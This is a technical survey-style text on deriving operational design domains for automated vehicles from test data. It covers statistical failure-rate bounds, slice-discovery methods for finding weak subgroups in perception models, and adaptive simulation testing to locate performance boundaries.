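A kernel map shows which conditions the data contain but does not reliably show how often they occur, partly because it merges repeated records. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that testers of learned systems need these frequencies. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers were reversed. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7%.

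Wiesbrock therefore divides the ODD into classes of situations and gives each class a probability. There are too many combinations of attributes to list a probability for each, so the modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each attribute, such as how often it snows, and a rough description of how attributes depend on one another, such as that it does not snow in hot weather or that temperature rises towards midday and then falls. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps the stated frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.

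Testers can then draw representative test cases and calculate how many they need. For example, one of Wiesbrock's formulas gives roughly 15,400 cases for measuring a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within half its value, with 95% confidence. Testers can also reweight old test results to match the expected frequencies, or check whether training data over-represent some conditions.

The DLR method infers a boundary from recorded combinations, while Wiesbrock starts with an already described ODD and models what happens inside it. His frequencies for single attributes can come from weather or railway statistics, but the frequency of a combination such as snow at dusk depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. His worked example is a railway line, and he often assumes equal probabilities for simplicity.

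Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, estimate the distribution from camera images instead. They trained models on simulated driving scenes to predict the likely ranges of six weather parameters, including rain, fog and the sun's height. The models predict ranges because very different weather can produce almost identical images. All of the models were overconfident. Halin and colleagues treat each distribution of conditions as a domain, so a town with occasional fog and a town with constant fog are different domains, even if the thickest fog is the same in both. They define the ODD as the set of domains in which the system can be used safely, as established by design or testing.

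An average over expected frequencies has the same weakness as an average over routes. In an example from Wiesbrock, a detector that misses two in 100 million people with dark skin still roughly meets an overall limit of one in 100 million, because it misses far fewer people with light skin. He therefore applies the limit to each group separately. A representative sample may also contain too few cases of rare weather to show whether the vehicle copes with it, and reweighting cannot help if there are no test results for that weather.

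## Dividing the conditions by measured performance

A coverage map ignores how well the system performed. When developers have test results, they can divide the condition space into parts, measure how often the system fails in each, and build the domain from the parts that pass:

1. Attach the attributes and a pass or fail to every test record.
2. Split the condition space into parts that a person can describe, such as "night, rain".
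3. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each part.
4. Keep the parts whose upper bound is below the limit.
5. Leave everything else outside the domain, including parts with too few tests or none.

A part with no tests has an upper bound of 100%, so it fails automatically. Noticing such a part is harder, because it doesn't appear in the results. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) proposes sorting test drives into a tree of classes, built from the kinds of labels used to specify ODDs, and looking for empty classes.

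### One bad cell in four

A hypothetical pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most 2% of pedestrians. Its developers have 10,000 test results, each labeled with the time of day and the weather.

| Conditions | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Day, rain | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Night, dry | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
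| Night, rain | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| All rain | 2,500 | 45 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| All night | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| All tests | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The detector's measured miss rate is well below the limit overall, below it for rain as a whole, and exactly at it for night as a whole. Someone who checked one attribute at a time might therefore accept all four cells, even though the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 when it rains at night.

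Using upper bounds for one attribute at a time would detect the problem, since rain and night would both fail, but it would exclude too much. If the tests reflect how often each condition occurs, leaving out all rain and all night would exclude 40% of driving, while leaving out only rainy nights would exclude 5%.

### The exact binomial bound

The detector failed 15 of 1,500 tests on dry nights, but its true failure rate could be above 1% if the developers were lucky. The Clopper-Pearson bound limits how much luck they may assume. For *k* failures in *n* tests, it is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer is exactly 5%:

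Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. For dry nights the solution is about 1.5%. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution. The common normal approximation is inaccurate when failures are rare, and it gives an upper bound of zero when there are none. With no failures in *n* tests, the exact upper bound *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes it roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a failure rate is below 2% therefore takes 149 tests without a failure, or 236 tests with one.

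The 95% confidence level applies to each part separately. If a developer checks 20 parts whose true rates are all just over the limit, about one will pass by chance. The bound is also too optimistic if the developer used the same results to decide where to split, so the final check needs fresh data.

### Frames from the same drive

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but video frames from one drive are not. If a detector finds or misses a person in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next, because the person, the light and the background have barely changed.

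Suppose the 1,500 dry-night results are frames from 15 drives, 100 from each, and all 15 failures come from one drive past an unlit bus stop. This evidence is closer to one failure in 15 tests than to 15 failures in 1,500.

Developers can correct for this with a bootstrap that redraws whole drives instead of single frames. Each draw contains 15 drives, with repeats allowed, and the 95th percentile of the resulting failure rates becomes the upper bound. Because some draws omit the bad drive and others include it two or three times, the bound for dry nights rises from 1.5% to 3%, and the cell fails.

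This correction is unreliable when there are few drives. If each of the 15 drives had contained exactly one failure, every draw would give 1%, which is lower than the binomial bound, and if none had, every draw would give zero. A cautious developer would use the larger of the two bounds, or treat each drive as a single test. Fifteen drives without a failure show only that fewer than about 18% of such drives would contain one. The developer needs more drives, because more frames from the same ones would barely help.

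### How finely to divide

Dividing conditions into smaller cells makes it less likely that a cell with a low overall failure rate includes conditions with a high one, but it leaves fewer tests in each cell. Suppose the developers split dry nights into ten cells by speed and road type, with 150 independent tests in each. A cell can pass only if it has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1% everywhere, each cell has a 22% chance of passing, so the developers would exclude about eight of the ten cells even though all of them meet the limit. With 20 cells of 75 tests, none could pass, because even 75 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3.9%.

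Wiesbrock proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a part. He concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. It is also hard to confirm, since 150 tests are too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. There are also always more attributes to divide by, which *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) arranges in seven levels of detail, with the whole domain at the top and single objects in the middle.

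Developers can sensibly start with a few attributes that should matter for physical reasons and split further only where the results or a known hazard suggest a difference. They can then run additional tests on cells near the limit. Merging cells just because the merged cell passes would again hide poor performance on rainy nights.

### Trees, subgroups and micro-domains

A decision tree finds the splits automatically. It starts with all the records, tries every attribute and cut-off, and keeps the split that best separates passes from failures, then repeats this within each part. In the example, it would first separate day from night (0.6% against 2.0%) and then split night into dry and rain (1% against 5%). A rule list expresses a similar division as a sequence of if-then rules and applies the first one that matches.

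Both methods assign every possible condition to some part, even untested ones. If the developers have no tests in snow and the tree only separates "rain" from "no rain", it puts a snowy afternoon in the day-dry part and assigns it that part's 0.5% failure rate. Developers must therefore limit each part to the conditions they tested, and a rule list should end with "otherwise outside".

Subgroup search looks only for the worst combinations. SliceLine, one such algorithm, scores each slice by how far its error rate exceeds the average, minus a penalty for being small:

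score = 0.95 × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (N − n) / n

Here *n* is the number of records in the slice, *N* is the total, and 0.95 is the usual weight. Rainy nights score 3.4, all nights 1.0 and all rain 0.8, so the search ranks the right cell first. But a slice that isn't on the list of worst slices may still fail to meet the limit, so developers still need a bound for every part they want to include.

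Engineers can also define the divisions themselves. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes dividing an ODD into micro-domains (µODDs), each with its own bounds on conditions such as road grip. In its example, two cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The safe following distance is 727 m if the rear car may be on ice while the front car has excellent grip, but about 40 m if both are on good roads, with the rear car braking at 0.6–1.0 g and the front car at 0.7–1.0 g. Without the division, the vehicle would have to keep 727 m everywhere.

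These numbers come from a braking formula instead of test failures, but the proposed criteria for splitting also suit measured data. A split is worthwhile only if it allows noticeably less cautious driving in a common situation and the vehicle can tell which part it is in. Some parts should cover steady conditions, while others should cover conditions that may change, such as roads with patches of ice. The paper also proposes a defensive mode that would usually bring the vehicle to a stop outside the defined ODD. A developer could start with a vehicle that drives below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then permit higher speeds in each micro-domain as testing supports them.

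Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested micro-domains on a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard. They fixed the weather as clear and sunny, divided the route into four scenarios by track layout, and used cubes as obstacles. They ran eight variations, each without a cube and with cubes measuring 0.5 to 3 m, for a total of 56 test runs. In the reported tests beyond the first switch, the locomotive stopped safely for cubes of up to 1.5 m on its own track but failed to do so for cubes of 2 m or more, because its default settings did not group the laser points of large objects correctly. It also stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points.

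The study's main merit is that its small, controlled division made these faults easy to trace. It gives no failure rates because each case ran once, and a single pass only puts an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Schäfer and Cichon used the results to find defects to repair, which is often better than excluding large obstacles from the domain.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*, define the domain as a region in a space of speeds and distances, without dividing it into named parts. The space has three dimensions for following another car and up to 17 for mixed traffic. They object to a single failure rate because one safe mile through evening crowds in New York would count the same as one on the same streets when empty at 3 a.m. Their region captures that difference,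 but an operator can't easily turn 17 dimensions into a rule about when to send the vehicle out. In their examples, weather and road friction count as disturbances, not as dimensions of the domain.

### Searching for weaknesses along predefined dimensions

Driving datasets rarely record every attribute a developer wants to split on. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) add the missing attributes automatically. They choose attributes such as age, skin colour, clothing colour and blur from published ODD descriptions of pedestrians. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, labels each cropped pedestrian image. SliceLine then searches for groups of pedestrians, defined by one or two attributes, on which the tested model performs poorly. The researchers left out pedestrians who appear small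 in the image, who are hard to label and often far away.

They applied the method to three existing models, each on a different dataset:

| Dataset and model | Overall error | Worst slice | Pedestrians in slice | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

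The errors in the last column are "corrected" because CLIP often assigns the wrong label, which mixes good and bad cases. Suppose a labeller sorts the night images in the four-cell example. It is right about 80% of the images it calls rainy and 95% of those it calls dry. The failure rate in the "rainy" group is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, and in the "dry" group it is 1.2%. Gannamaneni and colleagues undo the mixing with this formula:

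corrected error = [e₁ × q − e₀ × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the error rates in the groups with and without the label, and *p* and *q* are the shares of correct labels in those groups. In the example, this gives (4.2% × 0.95 − 1.2% × 0.2) / 0.75 = 5%, the true rate. To estimate *p* and *q*, the researchers checked 60 pictures by hand for each attribute value. For pairs of attributes, they combined these figures instead of checking every pair.

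The correction could be tested on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs which already has attribute labels. A model meant to recognise a person often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels and 61% after correction, compared with 69% using the true labels. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, raising the estimate from 33% to 69% when the true figure was 51%. The correction improved the ranking of weak slices, but an 18-point overestimate matters when comparing the result with a 2% limit.

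The formula divides by *p* + *q* − 1, so poor labels magnify any difference between the groups. On BDD100k, only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were correct. The divisor is therefore 0.19, which makes the gap more than five times as large. Each share also has a standard error of about 0.06, so the divisor could plausibly be close to zero. All five of the worst BDD100k slices include "not blurry", but this is weak evidence of a real problem, because the labels are unreliable and it would be strange for a detector to do worse on sharp pictures.

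The labels for skin colour on Cityscapes are better but still poor, with 55% of the "dark" labels and 95% of the "white" ones correct. The formula also assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. If CLIP tends to label people in shadow as dark-skinned, and the detector tends to miss people in shadow, part of the apparent weakness on dark-skinned people may come from lighting. That weakness is serious enough to justify checking the labels for the whole slice by hand.

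If the weakness is real, the developers can't solve it by excluding dark-skinned adults from the domain, because an operator can't keep them off the street. The developers must repair the model or exclude broader conditions until it detects everyone in the remaining domain well enough. A search like this also misses any weakness that the chosen attributes can't describe.

### Smooth models and monotone assumptions

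Hard partitions create sudden jumps. A tree may assign one failure rate to pedestrians 14.9 m away and a much higher one to those at 15.1 m, although the detector hardly changes over 20 cm. A smooth model instead estimates the failure probability as a continuous function of the conditions. Logistic regression, the most common choice, adds up the effects of the attributes on the log-odds of failure:

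log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × night + β₂ × rain

The model can make better use of sparse data, because tests in light and heavy fog both help estimate the failure rate in moderate fog. But it can also produce a confident estimate for conditions with no test data. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector had never tested it in rain at night. Rain doubles the odds of failure by day, and so does darkness in dry weather. The model would therefore predict a failure rate of 1.99% for rainy nights, just inside the limit, when the true rate is around 5%. Adding a term for the combination would fix this, but estimating that term would require tests in rain at night.

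Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, compared hard and smooth methods on a pedestrian detector, YOLOv3, in simulated German city traffic. They recorded weather, distance and occlusion, and trained each method on about 1.2 million data points to predict when the detector would be wrong. They used about 400,000 more points to set upper bounds at 99.99% confidence and another 400,000 for evaluation. The weather in these last two sets followed ten years of German observations. They kept each recording sequence within one of the two sets so that near-identical frames would not appear in both. This alone does not widen the bounds to allow for dependence between frames.

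Gerber and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and what happened, where lower is better. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.119, and the single tree scored 0.122. Trees with gradual boundaries did worse, scoring between 0.136 and 0.163. They found that the single tree almost never understated the error rate, while all the smoother methods were overconfident.

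That last comparison may exaggerate the tree's advantage. Measuring overconfidence requires grouping cases with similar predictions and comparing each group's prediction with its actual error rate. A smooth model gives almost every case its own prediction, so if the groups contain only identical predictions, many will hold a single case with an error rate of 0% or 100%. The reported figures fit this explanation, but the single tree nearly matched the best smooth method on the total Brier score, which does not depend on the grouping. The tree is also useful for drawing a domain because each part can have its own count and bound.

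Monotone regression makes a weaker assumption than logistic regression. It requires only that the failure rate never falls as an attribute such as fog gets worse, not that the curve has a particular shape. This can help cells with little data qualify for the operating domain. Suppose a detector passes 75 independent tests in moderate fog and 75 in thick fog. Taken separately, each cell has an upper bound of 3.9% on its failure rate. But if the failure rate in moderate fog is no higher than in thick fog, the thick-fog tests also count as evidence for moderate fog. The bound for moderate fog then falls to just under 2%, so moderate fog qualifies and thick fog remains outside the domain.

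It is reasonable to assume that more fog never improves a camera detector's performance when distance, lighting and the mix of pedestrians stay the same, because fog removes contrast and adds no useful information. The assumption is less reliable for the whole vehicle's collision rate, which could fall in thick fog because the vehicle may slow down or there may be less traffic. Some attributes have no such order. Low sun can be harder for a camera than full darkness, and a wet road is more dangerous near freezing than on a warm day.

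Even an obvious ordering of conditions by difficulty can fail in a particular system. Schäfer and Cichon's locomotive stopped for the small cubes but not for the large ones, although one would expect larger obstacles to be easier to detect. A monotone model would have averaged out this reversal. Developers should check the raw failure rates against the directions they expected before fitting such a model.

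## Finding groups of failures that the listed conditions miss

On dry days, the pedestrian detector in the four-cell example missed 30 of 6,000 pedestrians, so that cell passed easily. Suppose 100 of those pedestrians were pushing bicycles and the detector missed 20 of them, a 20% miss rate and ten times the limit. Nobody recorded bicycles as an attribute, and the detector missed only ten of the other 5,900 pedestrians, so the problem doesn't show up in the cell's average miss rate of 0.5%.

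A region with a 2% failure limit can contain a group on which the model fails every time, if the group makes up less than 2% of the tests. Dividing the region by more of the listed attributes doesn't help if none of them separates the group from the rest. Developers therefore also search their test results for groups that the list does not describe.

### A margin above the average

Researchers call such a group a slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require its expected loss to exceed the overall expected loss by more than a margin ε:

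E[loss | slice] − E[loss] > ε

If the loss is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one, the expected loss is the miss rate. The group should also be coherent, meaning its members share something a person can recognise. Without this requirement, the detector's 90 misses would form a slice with a miss rate of 100%, and the developers would learn nothing from it.

This definition compares a group's failure rate with the average, but an operating domain depends on a fixed limit. For a detector with an overall miss rate of 0.9% and a limit of 2%, the margin should be 1.1 percentage points, because a larger one would overlook groups that exceed the limit. A model that fails 5% of the time everywhere has no slices, but it still should not pass.

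### Searching combinations of attributes

Slice Finder, a tool that Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches the attributes that developers have recorded. It starts with single values, such as "night", and then adds further attributes. It compares each slice with all the remaining data in two ways. Welch's t-test checks whether the difference in loss could easily be chance, and the effect size φ measures the difference relative to the spread of the individual losses:

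φ = √2 × (slice loss − remaining loss) / √(slice variance + remaining variance)

Slice Finder lists the slices that pass both tests, starting with those defined by the fewest attributes. It leaves out a slice if a simpler version of it passes. *AutoSlicer* (2022) similarly combines a significance threshold with a minimum slice size.

Effect size is a poor filter for rare failures. In the four-cell example, the detector misses 5% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 0.7% otherwise. The t-statistic is 4.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the effect size is only 0.26 because most individual losses are zero in both groups. Chung and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A developer who ignored effects below medium would discard a cell where the detector misses pedestrians seven times as often as elsewhere.

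Like SliceLine, Slice Finder cannot find people with bicycles unless someone has recorded bicycles.

### Clustering the failures

Other methods use embeddings instead of a list of attributes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image, and similar images get similar numbers. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes two well-known examples of these methods. Spotlight looks for areas of the tested model's own embedding space where failures are common. Domino clusters failures in the embedding space of CLIP, an image-text model, and then builds a description of each cluster from a prepared set of phrases.

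These methods group the failures before identifying what each group has in common, and that second step often works poorly. An embedding mixes colour, pose, background and much else, so images can be close together for reasons unrelated to the failure. Chen and colleagues quote one automatic description, "a photo of skiing at sandal".

Yu and colleagues try to get more interpretable groups by making coherence part of the search. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in embedding space to approximate the data manifold, the curved surface on which images tend to lie. A group's manifold compactness is the average number of links from each member to other members.

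Their algorithm gives each image *i* a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here *q* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. The weights can add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and the highest-weighted images, up to that share, become the slice. To find another slice, the developer removes these images and repeats the search. The algorithm always returns a group of the chosen size, even if the model's errors are scattered at random, so the developer must still compare the group's loss with the margin.

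Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on dcbench, a benchmark with 886 settings. Each setting contains a trained image classifier and a known group of images on which the classifier does badly because of a misleading correlation, a rare subclass or wrong labels. The score is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known group.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
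|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The new method wins clearly, but about four or five of its ten top images still come from outside the group.

On BDD100K, a set of driving images, the algorithm found a group in which a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. In another group, its average precision for traffic lights was 57.3%, compared with 69.2% overall. The sampled images from both groups showed night scenes, which almost any list of driving conditions would already include. A test on chest X-rays is better evidence that the method can find an unlisted condition. The model had to recognise illness, and in the group where it performed poorly, the sampled images of ill patients all showed the chest from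 the front.

### When errors belong to objects

Most of these methods were built for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector may find 11 of the 12 pedestrians in a street image. If a method marks the whole image as a failure, the 11 successes make it harder to see what the failures have in common. Detectors can also err in two ways, by missing real objects (false negatives) or by reporting objects that are not there (false positives). A detection usually counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes is more than half of the total area they cover.

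A relation between objects may also cause an error. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a dumpster that looks like a truck. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record what is hiding the bicycle, so the researchers examine individual objects and the image regions where errors occur. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the top ten results were correct when they compared single faces, and six when they compared whole images.

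In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) also work with single objects. They crop each object with some of its surroundings and outline it in red. They then use vision-language models, which can describe images and answer questions about them, to find a sentence that describes one set of objects better than another. A developer could use this method to compare missed pedestrians with detected ones.

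Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, contains 180 pairs of image sets from web searches and 140 pairs from the driving datasets KITTI, nuImages and Waymo. The researchers also dilute the sets so that the correct description applies to only a few images. This is realistic, since people pushing bicycles would account for only 20 of the detector's 90 misses.

### Asking a language model what might go wrong

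HiBug2 uses a language model, GPT, to write the missing list of attributes. GPT generates attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images, and then tags every image. An algorithm tries combinations of tags, drops those with fewer than ten examples, and keeps the rest only if performance on them is at least a set amount below average.

Chen and colleagues applied it to cars and pedestrians in 2,481 KITTI images, using combinations of three attributes and a margin of 0.2 in average box overlap. They found 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8, almost twice the number of images, and 2,014 for CO-DINO, which had the fewest of the four detectors. Many of the slices overlap, and there are too many for a team to investigate them all.

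GH-ESD produces a shorter list by testing full descriptions:

1. A language model suggests reasons why a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". It also derives descriptions from captions of image regions.
2. A vision-language model judges whether each object fits a description. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" become a score between 0 and 1.
3. Among objects that score above 0.5, a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

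The method kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the trend was inconsistent. Cars hidden by trees remained undecided because there were too few examples.

The trend test is a reasonable defence against descriptions that the vision-language model matches wrongly, but it does not show whether a group's failure rate exceeds the domain's limit. If a detector missed half of all matching objects, however well they matched, there would be no trend, and the test could discard a serious group of failures. The failure rate can also rise with match quality while staying below the limit. Developers should therefore calculate each group's failure rate as well.

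To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images. They collected the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, and three experienced researchers defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD's precision over the top ten results was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the expert slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. The evaluation used the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge the matches, and GH-ESD uses the same model to generate its descriptions.

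The benchmark is easier than real use in one important way, because the researchers replaced every wrong prediction outside the expert slices with the correct answer. The methods therefore never had to separate those slices from other errors. A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct description. For people inside cars whom detectors missed, nine of GH-ESD's top ten results were right, but it described the group as "out of focus person". A developer who acted on that description might collect blurred photographs when the detector needed more pictures of people behind windscreens.

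### Sixteen cars in the snow

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the search to people. It clusters a detector's errors using embeddings of both the object and its surroundings, then uses language models to write an explanation for each cluster. Users can inspect the clusters, select other clusters on a map, or search for a condition by describing it.

Six industry practitioners who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried the tool for half an hour each. Three of them examined a car detector trained on general photographs from the PASCAL dataset. The tool sorted the detector's 752 correct detections, 186 false positives and 209 false negatives into 13 slices, including airports, buses, overlapping cars, and motorcycles that the detector mistook for cars.

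One expert noticed snow in some of the images. He searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until the results contained five false positives and eight false negatives. The detector's precision on these results was 0.38 and its recall was 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 overall. He concluded that snow cover, branches and poor visibility could affect detection.

The figures imply only three correct detections, since 3/(3 + 5) is 0.38 and 3/(3 + 8) is 0.27. The slice therefore contains 16 cases. Even if these were a random sample of cars in snow, the 95% interval for recall would be 6% to 61%.

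A worse problem is that the snowy cars were not a random sample. The tool searches explanations of errors, then adds only correct detections whose embeddings are close to the errors. If the detector had also found 30 snowy cars that looked different from the missed ones, recall would be 33 out of 41, or 80%, and snow would make no visible difference. The expert's suspicion is plausible, but testing it would require labeling every snowy image and counting all the cars in them.

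### Exclude, retrain or reject

When developers check some slices, they find that the labels were wrong and the model was right. An expert who examined the airport slice said, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." Developers should also confirm the slice on fresh data and test whether its failures make the whole vehicle unsafe. For example, the campus shuttle's camera may miss people with bicycles, but its lidar brake may still stop the shuttle in time.

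If the slice is real and dangerous, the simplest response is to exclude it from the domain. This works for snow, because an operator can describe it, check the forecast and keep the vehicle parked. The vehicle can also sense snow without first detecting a car. Excluding airports works too, because they are on the map. But excluding people pushing bicycles doesn't work, because a vehicle that fails to detect them can't tell that it has left its domain.

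Developers must try to repair such a weakness, usually by retraining the model with more examples. Yan and colleagues did this for eight slices on which a person detector was weak. One more round of training on images resembling those slices raised its mean average precision from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, while a round on the original data instead lowered it to 0.727. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with emphasis on images of bicycles partly hidden by people, which raised its score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining raised the score to only 28.6, but the targeted version used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference.

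Repairing one slice can reduce accuracy on others. Chen and colleagues retrained an image classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that did not overlap. Developers need to retest the entire domain after a repair. More training may also do little for some slices. The four KITTI detectors shared 86% of their worst slices on average, which suggests that those objects are simply hard to detect.

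If repair fails, the developers have to reject a wider region that they can describe and the vehicle can recognise. For the shuttle, this might be the path past the bicycle racks or, if people push bicycles everywhere on campus, the whole dry-day cell, even though its average met the limit. Rejecting the whole cell would heavily restrict when the shuttle can run because of a group that makes up one pedestrian in 60, but the detector misses one in five people in that group.

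### What an empty search shows

A thorough search that finds no more slices does not show that a domain is safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated descriptions may be incomplete and that statistics may not reveal failures that are rare in the data. Their 90% coverage refers only to slices that experts had already defined, and nobody knows how many others exist. In the VISLIX study, an expert looking at the map noticed a dense cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not marked as a slice. The person detector's precision there was only 0.32.

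Rare groups are especially easy to miss. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, 2,500 tests will include two or three wheelchair users on average, below HiBug2's minimum of ten. The developers would need about 10,000 tests to expect ten.

Lowering the minimum slice size produces false slices instead. Chung and colleagues note that eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding, and slice searches run thousands of tests. If a detector missed 10% of objects regardless of conditions, and a search checked 10,000 groups of ten objects for miss rates more than 20 percentage points above average, about 130 groups would qualify by chance.

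Statistical corrections can reduce the number of false slices. Slice Finder uses α-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. But a stricter test also rejects more small but real groups, and only more data can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

HiBug2 can also predict error-prone slices beyond the available data. It either replaces one tag in a known slice with a similar one or uses GPT to suggest new combinations of tags. YOLOv8 performed 65% worse than its overall level on slices predicted by the first method and 18% worse on those predicted by the second. Developers could use such predictions to decide what to record or simulate next.

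They can also measure how much their search is likely to miss by creating weaknesses on purpose, as in dcbench, and checking whether the search finds them. For example, they could train a copy of the detector without any pictures of people carrying umbrellas. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, finding none in the real detector is meaningful evidence against weaknesses of similar size and kind. It is still not evidence about wheelchair users if the test data contain none.

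## Locating performance boundaries with adaptive simulation tests

Recorded drives cover only the conditions the vehicle happened to encounter. In simulation, developers can choose every test, so they can concentrate on conditions where the outcome is uncertain.

The obvious approach is to test a grid, which covers every combination of a few values per parameter. With ten values each and one minute per run, two parameters need 100 runs (less than two hours), five need 100,000 (about ten weeks) and ten need 10 billion (about 19,000 years). Testing fewer values saves time but locates the boundary less precisely. With 1,000 tests spread over five parameters, the grid in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) had only four values for each.

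A surrogate model makes better use of the same testing budget. It is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and uses the results of completed tests to predict the outcomes of others. Developers use its predictions to choose the next test, and finally to draw the performance boundary, the surface that separates conditions where the vehicle meets its requirement from those where it does not.

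### Finding, tracing and counting failures

The best next test depends on what the developers want to know. In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three tasks that people often treat as one.

Falsification searches for any failure by moving towards the worst predicted result, and it can stop at the first crash. This is useful for debugging, but one crash gives little information about where the vehicle is safe.

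Boundary identification needs tests on both sides of the limit, along its whole length. Winkelmann and colleagues favour conditions where the predicted outcome is close to a coin toss, using the score

a(x) = 1 − 2 |P(failure at x) − 0.5|

which is 1 when failure and success are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Estimating how often failures would occur in real traffic also requires the probability *p*(x) of meeting each condition x. The corresponding score is P(failure at x) × *p*(x), which is higher for failures that are more likely to happen. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues use adaptive importance sampling to make this estimate for a complete driving system, including its learned perception. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this by weighting the results. If a type of cut-in is 100 times as common in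 the tests as on the road, each of its results gets a weight of one hundredth.

Inferring an operating domain mainly requires finding the boundary of reliable performance. Developers should not use the results of these boundary tests to estimate the vehicle's overall failure rate. If they chose most tests because the vehicle was about equally likely to pass or fail, about half will fail, however safe the vehicle is in ordinary traffic.

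### Gaussian processes

Most boundary searches use a Gaussian process as the surrogate. It treats test results as related, and a kernel sets how quickly the relation weakens with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel from the DLR coverage map, multiplied by *s*²:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where *s* is how much results typically vary and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly how far conditions must differ before one result is little guide to another.

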